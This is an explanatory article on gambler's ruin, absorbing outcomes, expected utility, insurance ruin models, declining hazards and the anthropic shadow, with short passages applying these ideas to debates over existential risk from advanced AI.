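# Gambler's ruin, ergodicity and unrecoverable outcomes in the debate over AI risk

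## Absorbing outcomes, repeated risk and expected value

Gambler's ruin is a problem in probability theory about a player who bets repeatedly and can lose everything he has to bet with. Writers on risk have applied the idea to firms, species and humanity as a whole, and some now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Russian roulette is a simple example of a game that a single loss ends. A player loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger. He has a five-in-six chance of surviving one round. If he plays once a day, spinning the cylinder each time, he is more likely than not to be dead after four days, and his chance of surviving thirty days is about 1 in 240.

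Death is an absorbing state, one that a process never leaves after entering it. Ruin is entry into an absorbing state in which everything at stake is lost. The hazard is the probability of ruin in one exposure or one period, given survival so far. For the daily player, it is 1/6 every morning. On the first day, his chance of dying on exactly the tenth morning is only about 3%, because four in five players die before then. The hazard can also change between exposures. A player who spins the cylinder only once, before the first pull, faces a hazard of 1/6, then 1/5, and so on up to certain death at the sixth pull.

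### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

Let p be the hazard of a single exposure. The chance of surviving it is 1 − p. If the exposures are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chances of survival multiply. A player survives two exposures with probability (1 − p)^2 and n exposures with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin at some point within n exposures is whatever remains:

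1 − (1 − p)^n

For any fixed p above zero, the survival term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chance of ruin approaches 1. That chance reaches one half when n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p), which is close to 0.69 / p for small p.

| Hazard per exposure | Exposures until the chance of ruin reaches 50% | Exposures until it reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 4 | 17 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,930 | about 29,960 |

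A person who faces a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin every day has about a 50% chance of being ruined within nineteen years. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use the same daily figure in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* to explain how people misjudge repeated risks. A risk that small looks reasonable to take once, but the same reasoning makes it look reasonable again the next day, so a person who approves each exposure separately in effect approves all of them.

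Flood risk is a familiar example of the formula. In the 1960s the United States government based its flood insurance programme on the flood level that has a 1% chance of being matched or exceeded in any given year. This is known as the "100-year flood", a name that Holmes and Dinicola (2010), in *100-Year flood*, say often confuses people who don't know flood statistics. FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood* gives a house in a 100-year flood zone a 26% chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage, which matches the formula's result for p = 0.01 and n = 30. But a flood is not absorbing, because the owner repairs the house, faces the same 1% risk the following year and may have a second flood before the mortgage ends. The formula gives the chance of at least one event, and only an absorbing event is certain not to happen again.

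Adding up the risks of repeated exposures is a good approximation only while the total stays small. Ten independent exposures at 1% carry a combined risk of 9.6%, close to the sum of 10%, but a hundred carry 63%, far below the sum of 100%. On the day before Thanksgiving 2020, Fansher, Walls and colleagues tested ways of explaining cumulative risk (*Narrative visualizations*, 2025). They showed some participants a fictional community with a 4% rate of COVID-19 infection and put the risk at a dinner for ten at 40%, the sum of ten 4% risks. For ten independent guests the risk is about 34%, because addition counts a dinner with two infected guests twice. Earlier research that Fansher and colleagues review suggests that people relying on intuition underestimate cumulative risks on average, though that average may combine one group that underestimates badly with another that slightly overestimates.

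The chances of surviving different kinds of risk multiply just as they do for repeated exposure to a single risk. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the statistician and essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb gives the example of someone who rides a motorcycle, smokes, flies his own propeller plane and joins the mafia. Taleb therefore advises asking how much an exposure, repeated at a given frequency, shortens the life expectancy of whoever bears it. This is easy to calculate when each exposure has the same probability p of being fatal, because the average number of exposures up to and including the fatal one is 1/p.

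All of this assumes that p is known. A Russian roulette player can work it out by counting the chambers, but most people who face a chance of ruin can't. As Taleb put it in *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), "one does not observe the barrel of reality" (quoted in the online quotation collection WIST, 2025). Underestimating p matters a great deal over repeated exposures. Someone who thinks a hazard is 1 in 10,000 per exposure when it is really 1 in 100 expects to reach even odds of ruin after nearly 7,000 exposures, but reaches them after 69.

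### Expected value and expected utility

The psychologist Valerie Reyna has asked adults and teenagers whether it would ever make sense to play Russian roulette for a million dollars. According to a press report in Schneier on Security's *Teenagers and Risk Assessment* (2007), most adults say no at once, while teenagers often stop to calculate. The standard calculation is of expected value, which is the sum of the values of a gamble's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $50. One round of roulette for a million dollars has expected winnings of about $833,000, but its expected value also depends on the value the player puts on his death. If he counts it as a loss of more than $5 million, the expected value is negative.

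The same calculation applies to catastrophes. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) considers the possibility that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth. The most likely number of deaths is zero, but the expected number is the probability of catastrophe times the population, then about six billion. Kent therefore counted a risk as negligible only if its probability was far below one in six billion. One safety study's upper limit on the risk of catastrophe from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, was about one in 50 million over ten years, which allows for up to 120 expected deaths. This count excludes people who would have been born later.

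Risk neutrality means ranking gambles by expected value alone. A risk-neutral person doesn't care whether he holds the coin ticket or $50 in cash. Most people do care, and Daniel Bernoulli explained why in 1738 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells. A lottery ticket offers a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. A rich man has good reason to pay 9,000 for it but a pauper doesn't, because each extra ducat is worth less to a person the more he already has.

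Expected utility accounts for this. A utility function scores each outcome by how good it is for the person concerned, and the probabilities then weight those scores instead of the money. Two men who agree on the odds can therefore value the same ticket differently. If the score is the logarithm of total wealth, buying Bernoulli's ticket at 9,000 ducats is as good as a certain gain of about 950 for a man with a million ducats, but as bad as a certain fall to about 4,580 for a man with 10,000.

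An umbrella example in the same encyclopedia entry shows that the distances between the scores matter as well as their order. The chance of rain is 60%. Taking an umbrella scores 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home scores 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. Taking it has the higher expected score, 5 to 4. If the three scores are changed to 4, 8 and 2, their order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now wins by 4.4 to 4. Calculating the expected value of a gamble that risks ruin therefore requires knowing how much worse ruin is than the other outcomes, not just that it is the worst. In the standard theory, that difference must also be finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion article on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), explains that a utility function gives every outcome a real number, and no real number is infinite.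 Some chance of ruin, if small enough, is therefore worth taking for any real gain. Much of the disagreement about ruin is over whether to accept that consequence.

Fat tails concern the probabilities of outcomes, not the values assigned to them. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme events are common enough for a single one to dominate the total. Taleb and colleagues contrast body weight with wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people together. Fat tails and ruin are separate ideas, since roulette ruins gamblers without a fat tail, and novel sales have a fat tail but ruin nobody. They tend to cause trouble together because a long run of mild results is weak evidence about the worst result still to come. Taleb and colleagues cite the economic calm that began in the 1980s, which economists called the "great moderation".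 It misled people who judged risk from past data until the crash of 2008.

### Which losses are absorbing

Whether a state is absorbing depends on what counts as part of the game. Taleb and colleagues' usual example of ruin is a gambler who has lost his fortune and can't return to the table, but they also point out that he can earn more money. His loss is absorbing within the evening's play but may be temporary over his lifetime.

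Similarly, a company in financial trouble may reorganise and keep trading, but a liquidated one does not come back. Taleb's example of a long survivor is Goldman Sachs, which ran for about 130 years as a partnership with unlimited liability, meaning the partners were personally liable for its debts. He attributes its age to a refusal to accept even small chances of failure, but adds that it needed one bailout, after it had become a bank. The bailout somewhat weakens the example as evidence of prudence, but it shows that an outsider with money can make an otherwise absorbing state recoverable, though at great expense.

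An extinct species has no such outsider. Even after a terrible loss, a population of a few hundred animals may still recover, but it can't once none are left.

Gambler's ruin is hardest to apply to humanity. Extinction is plainly an absorbing outcome, but Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity must die out at some point, if only because of the eventual heat death of the universe. Proving that ruin is eventually certain therefore tells humanity very little about what to do, because it is certain under every policy. A policy can only change when extinction happens and what happens before it.

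Some absorbing outcomes would leave people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from a collapse that permanently destroys the capacity to restore a viable civilisation, and from a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future, which could coexist with material prosperity. All three are usually called existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster is not an existential catastrophe as long as survivors can rebuild.

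*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses the example of a totalitarian regime that controls the whole Earth, with only a slight chance of escape, to test whether an existential catastrophe must be permanent. It seems wrong to deny that the regime is an existential catastrophe, but odd to call it one if humanity later escapes, since the loss was then not permanent. The paper proposes defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, so the regime can qualify when it takes power. The formula for repeated exposure also applies to the chance of escape. If the regime had a 1-in-10,000 chance of falling in any year, it would have an even chance of lasting about 6,930 years. Because escape remains possible, the state isn't strictly absorbing. This makes little difference to people living under the regime,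 but it would affect a calculation over a long enough future.

### Two questions about ruin

One traditional argument for maximising expected utility relies on repetition. Over many independent trials of the same gamble, the average gain per trial is almost certain to be close to the expected value of one trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections, including that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and that the argument requires the trials to be independent. Ruin undermines the argument more directly, because a ruined player has no further trials to average over.

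*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance on every trip that someone destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely end up destroyed. Baumann and colleagues treat this as a failure of ergodicity, the condition under which the average along one long history equals the average over many copies at one moment.

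A more ordinary way to see the problem is to add up expected points over the robot's whole working life instead of one trip. Always taking the direct route gives a higher expected total than the safe route for careers of up to 22 trips, and a lower one for longer careers. Even with no limit on the number of trips, the direct route's expected total never exceeds 8,910 points, which the safe route passes on its 112th delivery. Plain expected value therefore favours the safe route for a long career, provided it is calculated over the whole career. The dispute is over whether every sound argument from ruin just calculates expected value over a longer period in this way, or whether some show a fault in expected value or expected utility itself.

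The other question is whether the development of advanced AI fits the assumptions behind the arithmetic. The daily roulette player faces the same hazard indefinitely and cannot recover from a bad result. AI might resemble that, with each new system bringing a fresh chance of disaster. It might equally resemble a single pull of the trigger, after which the survivors are safer than before. In that case, the size of the one risk matters far more than any theorem about repetition. Whether a bad result would be absorbing needs separate evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any realistic way to recover, and they hold that evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. For example, showing that an AI system can cause severe damage does not show that the damage would be beyond repair.

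## Gambler's ruin and the protection that reserves give

A Russian roulette player who spins the cylinder before each round faces the same risk of death however many rounds he has survived. A gambler who starts with many coins and bets one at a time is in a better position, because he goes broke only if his losses exceed his winnings by the amount he started with, and each win takes him further from that point. The gambler's ruin problem is to find the probability that he goes broke.

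Blaise Pascal posed an early version of the gambler's ruin problem to Pierre de Fermat in 1656. Pierre de Carcavi described it to Christiaan Huygens in a letter that September, which Richard Pulskamp translates in *Correspondence of Huygens Regarding Games of Chance* (2009). Two players compete over repeated throws of three dice. The first scores a point when the total is 11, and the second when it is 14. If a player scores while his opponent has points, he takes one away from his opponent instead of adding to his own score, so only the lead matters. Whoever first leads by 12 wins. Pascal doubted that Fermat could solve the problem, but Fermat replied at once that the odds in the first player's favor were between 1,156 and 1,157 to 1.

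Huygens published the problem in 1657, in a treatise that Leiden University lists as the first publication on probability. In his version, two players start with 12 coins each and play until one has all 24. They throw three dice, and one player wins a coin from the other on a total of 11 and loses one on a total of 14. Three dice make 11 in 27 ways and 14 in 15 ways, so the odds on each coin are 9 to 5. Huygens worked out that the odds on the whole game are 9^12 to 5^12, or about 1,156.8 to 1. A moderate advantage on each coin becomes a near-certainty of winning over a long enough game. Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (1713) gave the formula for any number of coins and any odds, as Avanzini, Bilancioni and colleagues (2023) recount in *Methods and Conversations in (Post)Modern Thermodynamics*.

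### Solving the problem

The derivation in Columbia University's *Gambler's Ruin Problem* needs only school algebra. A gambler starts with i dollars and bets one dollar at a time. He wins each bet with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p, regardless of earlier results. He stops when he has N dollars or none.

Let P(i) be his chance of reaching N dollars before going broke. Then P(0) = 0 and P(N) = 1. After one bet he has either i + 1 dollars or i − 1, and he is in the same position as someone who started with that amount. Therefore:

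P(i) = p P(i + 1) + q P(i − 1)

Because p + q = 1, the left side is the same as p P(i) + q P(i). Collecting the terms gives:

P(i + 1) − P(i) = (q/p) [P(i) − P(i − 1)]

So each extra dollar improves his chance by q/p times as much as the dollar before it. Write r for q/p. The first dollar is worth P(1), the second r P(1), the third r² P(1), and so on. The first i dollars together are worth:

P(i) = P(1) (1 + r + r² + … + r^(i−1)) = P(1) (1 − r^i) / (1 − r)

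Since P(N) = 1, P(1) must be (1 − r) / (1 − r^N), which leaves:

P(i) = (1 − r^i) / (1 − r^N)

The chance of ruin is 1 − P(i), because the game cannot go on forever. A run of N losses would end it from any position, and such a run comes sooner or later.

In a fair game r is 1, so the formula becomes 0/0. But each extra dollar then raises the chance of reaching the target by the same amount, so P(i) is i/N. Meyer (2013), in *Gambler's Ruin*, gives the examples of a player who turns $100 into $200 with probability 1/2, and one who turns $500 into $600 with probability 5/6. Fair games can also last surprisingly long. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, shows that a player with $1 and a target of $100 lasts 99 bets on average, even though half of such players go broke on the first bet.

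Now suppose the gambler has no target and his opponent has unlimited funds. This is the case of letting N grow without limit. If the game is fair, i/N shrinks to zero, so ruin is certain however much he starts with. It is also certain if the odds are against him. If he has an edge, r is below 1, r^N vanishes, and his chance of ever going broke is:

(q/p)^i

A player who wins 51% of his bets has r = 49/51, or about 0.961.

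| Starting units | Chance of ever going broke, with a 51% chance of winning each bet |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 50 | 14% |
| 100 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 0.03% |

Every 58 extra units cut the risk roughly tenfold. With a 50% chance of winning, every figure in the table would be 100%.

These are the chances of ruin over unlimited play, and they stay below 100% because the danger is mostly near the start. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) show in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* that, in a continuous version of the problem, the players who go broke take an average time equal to their starting distance from ruin divided by their average rate of gain. The same rule holds for unit bets. A 51% player gains 0.02 units a bet on average, so those who go broke from 10 units last 500 bets on average. A player who has climbed to 100 units has only a 1.8%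 risk of ruin, the same as someone who starts there.

### Small stakes and large ones

The formula counts money in units of the stake, so a player can change his risk without finding any more money. Someone with $100 who bets $10 at a time has 10 units, and with a 51% chance of winning each bet he has a 67% chance of eventual ruin. If he bets $1 at a time he has 100 units and the risk is 1.8%. The advantage of small stakes depends entirely on having an edge, as the chances of doubling $100 before losing it show:

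| Stake per bet | 51% chance of winning each bet | 50% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 98.2% | 50% | 1.8% |
| $10 | 59.9% | 50% | 40.1% |
| $100 | 51% | 50% | 49% |

Siegrist's equation for the player's average fortune explains the pattern. At even stakes, the average profit on a bet is 2p − 1 times the amount staked, so the 51% player gains 2 cents per dollar and the 49% player loses 2 cents. The average final fortune is therefore the starting fortune plus or minus 2% of the total staked. Since the player finishes with either nothing or the target, his chance of success is that average divided by the target. A single $100 bet costs the 49% player $2 on average. If he bets $1 at a time, he stakes an average of about $4,820 in total, which costs him about $96 of his $100. The 51% player stakes the same total on average and gains about $96.

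A player with an edge therefore wants to bet as much money in total as possible before stopping, and a player without one as little as possible. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that the best strategy in an unfavourable game is "bold play", which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. With $75 and a target of $100, the bold player first bets $25. If he loses, he bets his remaining $50. If each bet has a 49% chance of winning, this succeeds 74% of the time, while $1 bets succeed only 36% of the time. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) reviews this result and its counterpart, proved by Sheldon Ross, that a player with an edge who must bet whole units does best to stake one unit each time ("timid play").

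Bold play may not be the best strategy when the house limits the size of bets. Schweinsberg proved that if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, then at some fortunes a slightly smaller first bet gives a better chance of reaching the target. More importantly, bold play makes sense only for someone who must reach a target. Anyone else facing unfavourable odds keeps more money on average by not playing.

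Small stakes also make wealth grow more slowly. The player who bets $1 earns 2 cents a bet on average, and the player who bets $10 earns 20 cents. No stake gives both the fastest growth and the lowest risk of ruin. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for players who stake a fixed proportion of their wealth in continuous time. If falling to some threshold ends the game at a loss, the best proportion is below the Kelly fraction, the share that maximises long-run growth when no such threshold exists.

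### From gamblers to insurers

Columbia University's notes apply the formula to a simple insurance company. It earns $1 a day, and on some days a claim costs it $2, so its reserve goes up or down by $1 each day. The company is like a gambler playing against an opponent with unlimited funds. Its chance of ever being ruined is (q/p)^i if it makes money on average, and 1 if it doesn't.

Real claims vary in size and arrive at irregular times. The standard model that allows for this is the work of two Swedes, the actuary Filip Lundberg and the mathematician Harald Cramér. In the Cramér-Lundberg model an insurer starts with a reserve u and collects premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random, at an average rate λ, and their sizes are independent with average μ. At time t the insurer's surplus is:

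u + ct − (all claims so far)

Ruin happens if the surplus ever falls below zero. Claims cost λμ per unit of time on average, and the safety loading, θ, is the proportion by which premium income exceeds that cost:

θ = c / (λμ) − 1

The loading, θ, corresponds to the gambler's edge. Ruin is certain if it is zero or negative, but with a positive loading even an insurer with no reserve has some chance of surviving forever. *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019) gives that insurer's chance of ruin as 1/(1 + θ). With a 10% loading the chance is 91%, so a profitable price gives poor protection without a reserve.

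Lundberg's bound shows how much a reserve adds. It states that the chance of ruin with reserve u is at most:

exp(−Ru)

Here R, the adjustment coefficient, is the positive solution of λ(M(R) − 1) = cR, where M(R) is the average of exp(R × claim size). It is the only positive value for which the average of exp(−R × surplus) stays constant over time. That average starts at exp(−Ru). At ruin the surplus is negative, so exp(−R × surplus) is greater than 1. If the chance of ruin were greater than exp(−Ru), the ruined cases alone would push the average above its starting value, which is impossible. The gambler's formula holds for the same reason, because the average of (q/p)^fortune stays constant from bet to bet. A gambler who loses one dollar at a time hits zero exactly, so the bound becomes an equality.

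For one type of claim there is an exact answer. Suppose claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance that a claim exceeds y times the average is e^(−y). *Confidence intervals of ruin probability under Lévy surplus* (2021) gives the chance of ruin as:

(λμ/c) exp(−Ru), with R = 1/μ − λ/c

An insurer that receives 100 claims a year, averaging $10,000 each, and charges $1.1 million a year in premiums has a loading of 10%. With a reserve of $500,000, its chance of ever being ruined is 0.97%. Doubling the reserve to $1 million reduces that chance to about 0.01%, and raising the loading to 20% instead reduces it to 0.02%. These figures cover an unlimited future, whereas capital rules for insurers usually cover only the next year or so.

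The chance of ruin is very sensitive to errors in the inputs, because a mistake in R is multiplied by the size of the reserve. If the average claim is really $10,500, the insurer's loading is only 4.8%, and its chance of ruin with $500,000 is 11% instead of 0.97%. If the average is $11,000, the loading is zero and ruin is certain. An insurer can estimate the average from its own claims, but one whose estimate is 5% too low would see nothing unusual in a typical year.

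### When claims have a fat tail

Lundberg's bound requires a positive value of R that solves the equation. No such value exists for fat-tailed claims, because very large claims are common enough to make M(R) infinite for every positive R. This problem can arise in ordinary insurance too. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) models car claims with the lognormal distribution, for which M(R) is infinite in the same way.

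Fat tails also change how ruin happens. If a well-funded insurer fails, the cause is usually a long run of somewhat bad luck when claims are exponential, but one enormous claim when they are fat-tailed. Mathematicians call the fat-tailed pattern the principle of a single big jump. When the sum of n fat-tailed quantities is extremely large, it is almost always because one of them is, so the chance that the sum exceeds a high level is close to n times the chance that a single quantity does.

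A formula for the chance of ruin follows from this. *Notes on risk theory* (2011) treats the insurer's history as a series of drops, each taking the surplus below its previous lowest point. After each drop, the chance of another is 1/(1 + θ), which makes the average number of drops 1/θ. The insurer fails if the drops add up to more than u. For fat-tailed claims and a large reserve, the chance of ruin is therefore close to:

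(1/θ) × (chance that a single drop exceeds u)

The chance that a single drop exceeds u is the area under the curve P(claim > y) from y = u to infinity, divided by μ.

Suppose the insurer in the example still has 100 claims a year averaging $10,000, but the chance that a claim exceeds y times the average is now 1/(1 + y)². The chance that a single drop exceeds the reserve is then 1/(1 + u/μ). A reserve of $500,000 kept the chance of ruin under 1% when claims were exponential. With the new claims, the chance that some single drop exceeds that reserve is about 16%, before counting failures caused by several smaller drops. The insurer needs about $10 million to reduce the chance of ruin to a little over 1%. With the same $10 million, an insurer with exponential claims would have a chance of ruin of about 3 in 10^40. Doubling the reserve to $20 million only about halves the risk for the insurer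 with fat-tailed claims.

The two insurers might look alike for decades. A claim above $1 million would reach the fat-tailed company about once a century on average, so most of its managers would retire without seeing one. Its reserve still helps, and its chance of surviving forever is above zero, but each extra dollar adds far less safety than someone who assumed exponential claims would expect from Lundberg's bound.

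### What a reserve cannot cover

A reserve keeps the lifetime risk of ruin below certainty only if it is allowed to grow. A gambler who has a 51% chance of winning each bet and starts with 100 units has a 1.8% chance of eventual ruin if he keeps his winnings. If he instead spends any winnings that would take him above 100, his chance of ruin rises to 100%, because he is never more than 100 losses from zero and a long enough losing streak eventually comes. This takes about 63,000 bets on average, so he could easily think he was safe.

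The reserve must also be able to absorb the loss. Suppose the gambler lets his winnings grow, but each bet carries a 1-in-10,000 chance that a thief takes everything. As with any fixed hazard, ruin is then certain if he plays forever. Starting with a million units instead of 100 would make almost no difference, because the thief would take all of it. Fat-tailed claims are less extreme, since a large enough reserve can cover any particular claim.

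The same distinction applies outside gambling and insurance. A large population protects a species against harsh winters and local outbreaks of disease, but not against an event that kills every member. Reducing the hazard or facing it fewer times helps against that kind of risk.

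## When repeated small risks make ruin certain

A fixed hazard, however small, makes ruin certain if the exposures never stop. Ruin is not certain if the hazard falls fast enough, so it is false that any risk of ruin, repeated for long enough, ends in ruin. Writers on risk often make this broader claim, and Taleb's case for precaution uses it. A gambler who wins 51% of his bets and starts with 100 units could still go broke however long he has played, but his total risk over an endless game is only 1.8% because his hazard falls quickly as he gets richer.

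### How fast the hazard must fall

Call the hazard in the first period p_1, in the second p_2, and so on. The chance of surviving n periods is:

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

If no single period is certain to be fatal, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … is finite.

The proof uses the fact that 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), so the chance of surviving n periods is at most exp(−(p_1 + … + p_n)). If the sum grows without limit, this bound shrinks to zero and ruin is certain. If the sum is finite, then after some period the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of ruin in those periods can't exceed their sum, so anyone who gets that far has a better than even chance of surviving for ever. There is some chance of getting that far, because it takes only a finite number of periods.

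In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) gives the continuous-time version. The probability of survival falls exponentially with the total area under the hazard curve, so if that area is finite, there is some chance of surviving forever.

Three hazards that all start at 1% show how much depends on the rate of decline:

| Hazard | Sum of hazards | Chance of surviving 100 periods | 1,000 periods | 1 million periods | For ever |
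|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | infinite | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% divided by t in period t | infinite | 94.9% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 0 |
| Halves each period | 2% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

In the middle row, ruin is certain, but its probability reaches 50% only after about 7 × 10^29 periods. If the periods are years, that is far longer than the age of the universe. The average survival time is infinite, because a few very long survivals dominate the average. A proof that ruin is certain can therefore be correct yet irrelevant to any decision people will ever make.

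Ruin can also be likely without being certain. A hazard that starts at 50% and halves each period has a finite sum, so ruin isn't certain, but the chance of escaping it is only 29%. A hazard that falls steeply and then levels off above zero has an infinite sum. If it levels off at one in a million per period, ruin is eventually certain, though a survivor who reaches that level has even odds of lasting about another 690,000 periods.

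### Exposures that share a cause

Each p_t in the formula is the chance of ruin at step t, given survival until then. This condition matters when exposures share a cause. Suppose a forager picks twenty mushrooms of the same species and eats one a day. He thinks there is a 10% chance that the species is deadly, in which case any one of them would kill him. If he survives the first, the other nineteen are safe. His total risk is 10%, and it would still be 10% if he had picked a thousand. But if each mushroom is from a different species, and each species independently has a 10% chance of being deadly, his risk over twenty days is 88%.

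The risk of any single mushroom, judged before the first meal, is 10% in both cases. The hazards differ only after the first day, when they are zero for the forager with one species and 10% a day for the other.

Most real cases combine shared and independent risks. Suppose a single trial carries a 10% risk of ruin, half from a flaw common to every trial and half from independent bad luck. After twenty trials the total risk is about 68%. The common flaw adds to the total only once, while the independent risk accumulates with every trial and makes ruin certain if the trials continue forever. New AI systems could resemble either forager's mushrooms, since they might share one flaw or each bring a new one.

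### Learning from survival when the hazard is unknown

The first forager learns everything he needs from one meal. People usually learn less from surviving a risk, but they still learn something if the hazard is unknown.

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the standard example in 1814, using an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. In terms of ruin, a person faces the same hazard p in every trial but has no idea what it is, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is a uniform prior, a prior being the set of probabilities that someone holds before seeing the evidence. For a given p, the chance of surviving n trials is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, it is:

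1 / (n + 1)

Under a uniform prior on the hazard, someone who has survived n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of dying in the next one. The average hazard before the first trial is 50%. If the hazard were known to be 50%, the chance of surviving ten trials would be 0.1%, but under the uniform prior it is 9.1%. After 98 survivals, the chance that the next trial is fatal falls to 1%.

Each survival makes a low hazard more likely, because a high one would probably have killed the person already. As Ord puts it, the change is in the observer, and the trials themselves are no safer. He uses this to explain the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. Taleb had attributed the effect to things growing more robust under stress. Ord shows that it can also appear when the hazard is constant or even rising, as long as its size is uncertain.

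Ruin is still certain under the uniform prior, because the successive hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum. The result changes if the person gives some weight to a hazard of exactly zero. If he starts with a 10% belief in that and spreads the other 90% evenly over all possible hazards, his chance of surviving forever is 10%. After 98 survivals, he should be about 92% confident that the hazard is zero.

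This reassurance has a limit. Suppose someone thinks a hazard is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 per exposure. After 500 survivals, the odds are about 145 to 1 in favour of the lower figure, and his estimate of the next hazard has dropped from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 6,000. However long he survives, the estimate will never drop below 1 in 10,000. Ord makes the same point about the Lindy effect, which fades if the hazard is sure to be above some minimum.

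The longest human record of this kind is the survival of the species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so a higher risk is unlikely but plausible. Using the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* lowers the 1 in 87,000 bound to 1 in 870,000.

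These bounds apply only to hazards that have stayed constant or fallen. They don't cover nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, for which the record is far too short. By the one-in-ten test, the 81 years since 1945 rule out only annual hazards above about 1 in 35, and a hazard that high would make surviving a century very unlikely.

### The dispute over the anthropic shadow

Human extinction would leave no one to record it, so people can only study a history in which humanity survived. A species that survived terrible odds by luck would have the same unbroken past as one that was never in much danger. Some researchers have therefore concluded that survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

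*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes the best-known case for this view. The "shadow" is the set of past catastrophes that no observer could find in their own history. In the paper's example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a million-year period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption, 45 end in extinction, and 5 have an eruption and survivors. Only 1 in 11 of the 55 histories with survivors contains an eruption, so the true chance of 50% is 5.5 times the rate survivors would observe. If every eruption caused extinction, survivors would never find one in their past, however likely eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues therefore held that past frequencies deserve no confidence as a guide to events certain to cause extinction.

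In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had raised the same worry about physical disasters that might destroy the Earth. They used the date of the Earth's formation as evidence that didn't depend on survival. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the correction is a mistake. The 5.5 figure is what survivors would see if the true chance were 50%. But survivors don't know the true chance. They have to infer it from the record, and their survival is part of the evidence.

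A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose people have lived through 11 periods and find one eruption, which on average kills everyone nine times in ten. Compare a true chance of 1/2 per period with a true chance of 1/11:

- Survival through all 11 periods is about 281 times as likely if the chance is 1/11.
- Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1/2.
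- Together, the evidence favours 1/11 by about 72 to 1.

The second line is the anthropic shadow, a real effect, but the first line far outweighs it. The combined result of 72 to 1 is exactly what someone would get by ignoring the deaths and counting only the eruptions, because once the number of eruptions is fixed, the chance that none of them was fatal does not depend on the underlying rate.

Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who is in no danger from volcanoes on Earth and studies the same record as an Earthling, Jack. Only Jill could have found that Earth's people had died out. But both know that Earth's people survived, and both know everything else about Earth's history. It is hard to see why the two should disagree about the rate of eruptions, and anyone who defends the correction has to explain why they should.

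Survivorship bias is still a problem when someone selects cases because they survived. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. The researcher would have found ten centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had chosen ten young people at random and they had all reached 100, that would have been good evidence for the diet. Taleb's example of Goldman Sachs has the same problem, since a writer who looks for a long-lived partnership will find one no matter how many others have failed.

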